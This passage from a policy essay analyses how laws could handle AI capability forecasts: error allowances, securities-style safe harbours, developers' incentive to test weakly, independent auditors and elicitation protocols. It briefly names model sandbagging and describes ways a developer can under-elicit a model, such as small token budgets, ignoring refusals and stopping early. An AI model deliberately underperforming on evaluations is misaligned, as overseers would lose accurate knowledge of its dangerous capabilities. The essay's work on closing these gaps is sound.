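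A law that penalised developers for exceeding a stated capability could include the same kind of allowance. Like a factory's guard band, it would reduce the risk of the worse mistake, which for a fine is punishing a developer whose model didn't cross the threshold. The allowance has to go the other way for safeguards, because the worse mistake there is leaving a dangerous model without them. A score of 39 can therefore justify precautions even if it doesn't justify a fine.

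It is harder to set an allowance for error in capability tests than in radar guns or breath analysers, because no one has a model whose dangerous abilities are known exactly. Engineers can test a radar gun on a vehicle moving at a known speed, and a breath analyser on gas with a known alcohol content, so they know roughly how large the allowance should be. Capability testers can calculate an allowance for random error, but they have no agreed figure to add for poor elicitation or sandbagging.

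British law defines one drink-driving offence by the amount of alcohol in the driver's breath, so a prosecutor using it doesn't have to prove that the driver was impaired. An AI law could likewise define crossing a capability threshold as getting a particular score on a particular test, which would be much easier to enforce. Unlike drivers, though, developers can prepare for the test by training their models to do well or badly on a known set of tasks.

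### Protection for business forecasts

Investors can already lose money when an American company's forecast is wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over many of these "forward-looking statements". A company is protected if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. It is also protected if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

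Protection of this kind would suit capability forecasts because it separates a prediction from the facts behind it. Suppose a company predicts a 10% chance that its next model will cross the threshold, based on its latest model scoring 60% with a budget of 50 million tokens. Warnings about the future wouldn't excuse the company for lying about that result.

However, lawmakers should not copy the American rule unchanged. Some federal appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false. A developer that believed the chance was 35% could then file a forecast of 10% with adequate warnings and escape liability. The Act also does not require speakers to update their forecasts, and capability forecasts can become outdated within months.

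The protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it would not apply to Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court set a different standard for opinions in the documents companies file for such an offering. A sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but it can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. This is a better model for capability forecasts, since it would treat a developer's estimate of 10% as misleading if the filing didn't mention that its team had barely tested the current model.

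### The incentive to test weakly

These rules all work less well when the developer runs the test that decides whether its own forecast was right. If it predicted a low chance of crossing the threshold, it can make that forecast look accurate by giving the model a small token budget, not correcting for refusals, or stopping the test as soon as the score supports the forecast. It can also file a forecast so vague that no result would contradict it.

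Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If testing finds that it has, the developer would spend $10 million on safeguards and pay a $20 million fine for the missed forecast. With thorough testing that would find a crossing 90% of the time, the expected cost of safeguards and the fine is 0.1 × 0.9 × $30 million, or $2.7 million. With weak testing that would find it only 20% of the time, the expected cost is $0.6 million. Weak testing therefore saves the developer $2.1 million on average, plus the extra cost of thorough tests.

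Penalising weak testing can remove this advantage. If a regulator would catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be more than $8.4 million to outweigh the saving. California's maximum of $1 million per violation and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation would both be too low. An earlier federal draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If such penalties applied to weak testing, they could exceed $8.4 million after nine days.

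Removing the fine for missed forecasts would also help. Finding a crossing would then cost only the $10 million for safeguards, and weak testing would save $0.7 million instead of $2.1 million. In this example, the fine triples the financial incentive to test weakly.

The calculation leaves out reasons to test properly, such as the harm an unprotected model could do, the developer's liability for that harm, and many employees' concern for safety. But those reasons are weakest when a crossing would be hard to prove and its consequences would fall mostly on other people.

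### Independent testers

Having someone else run the tests is the most direct remedy. The European Commission's chapter generally requires independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. The external evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and free from its control in reaching conclusions. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

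The United States is moving in a similar direction. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would have licensed independent organisations to assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate.

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may worry about losing the next contract. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. The auditors would still need access to unreleased models and confidential research, which raises the risk of leaks. They may also be unable to publish the most important evidence.

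There may also be too few qualified people. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and covered only one threshold, and METR still could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Giving 15 companies the same scrutiny would take about 400 person-weeks for each threshold.

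### Fixed protocols and penalties for poor elicitation

A fixed protocol makes weak testing easier to prove. If the rules require 50 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per task and a rerun of every refused task, an inspector can check the logs. But a fixed protocol goes out of date, and developers can tune their models to it. The EU chapter requires elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art". That standard changes as methods improve, but a developer and a regulator could argue for months about what it required on a particular date.

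A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum protocol and revising it every six months. Developers would also have to report whether the score was still rising when the test ended. If it was, they would have to continue testing or accept a verdict of "undetermined". Testing would cost more for the strongest models, because their scores tend to keep rising for longest.

Penalties for poor elicitation should depend on what the testers did, not on what someone later achieved with the model. In Britain, a driver who refuses to give a breath sample without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver had been drinking. Similarly, a developer that ignored the protocol or concealed a tool failure could be liable whether or not its model had crossed the threshold. A developer that used the best methods known at the time should not be liable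 just because someone later published a better one.

Heavy penalties could push developers into wasteful testing, and thorough elicitation of a dangerous ability carries its own risks. For example, a model that testers have fine-tuned to help with biological weapons would be a target for theft. The law would therefore have to limit how far testers must go, ideally by specifying the attackers whose resources they should match.

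Investigating a complaint of weak testing may require running the test again. The EU chapter requires developers to keep descriptions of their models and evaluations for at least ten years after release, but not the checkpoint or the scaffold. An investigator in 2030 could read how a developer tested its model in 2026 but might be unable to find out what a better test would have shown. Requiring developers to keep the checkpoint, scaffold and tasks would solve this, though they would then have to keep guarding the old model's weights.
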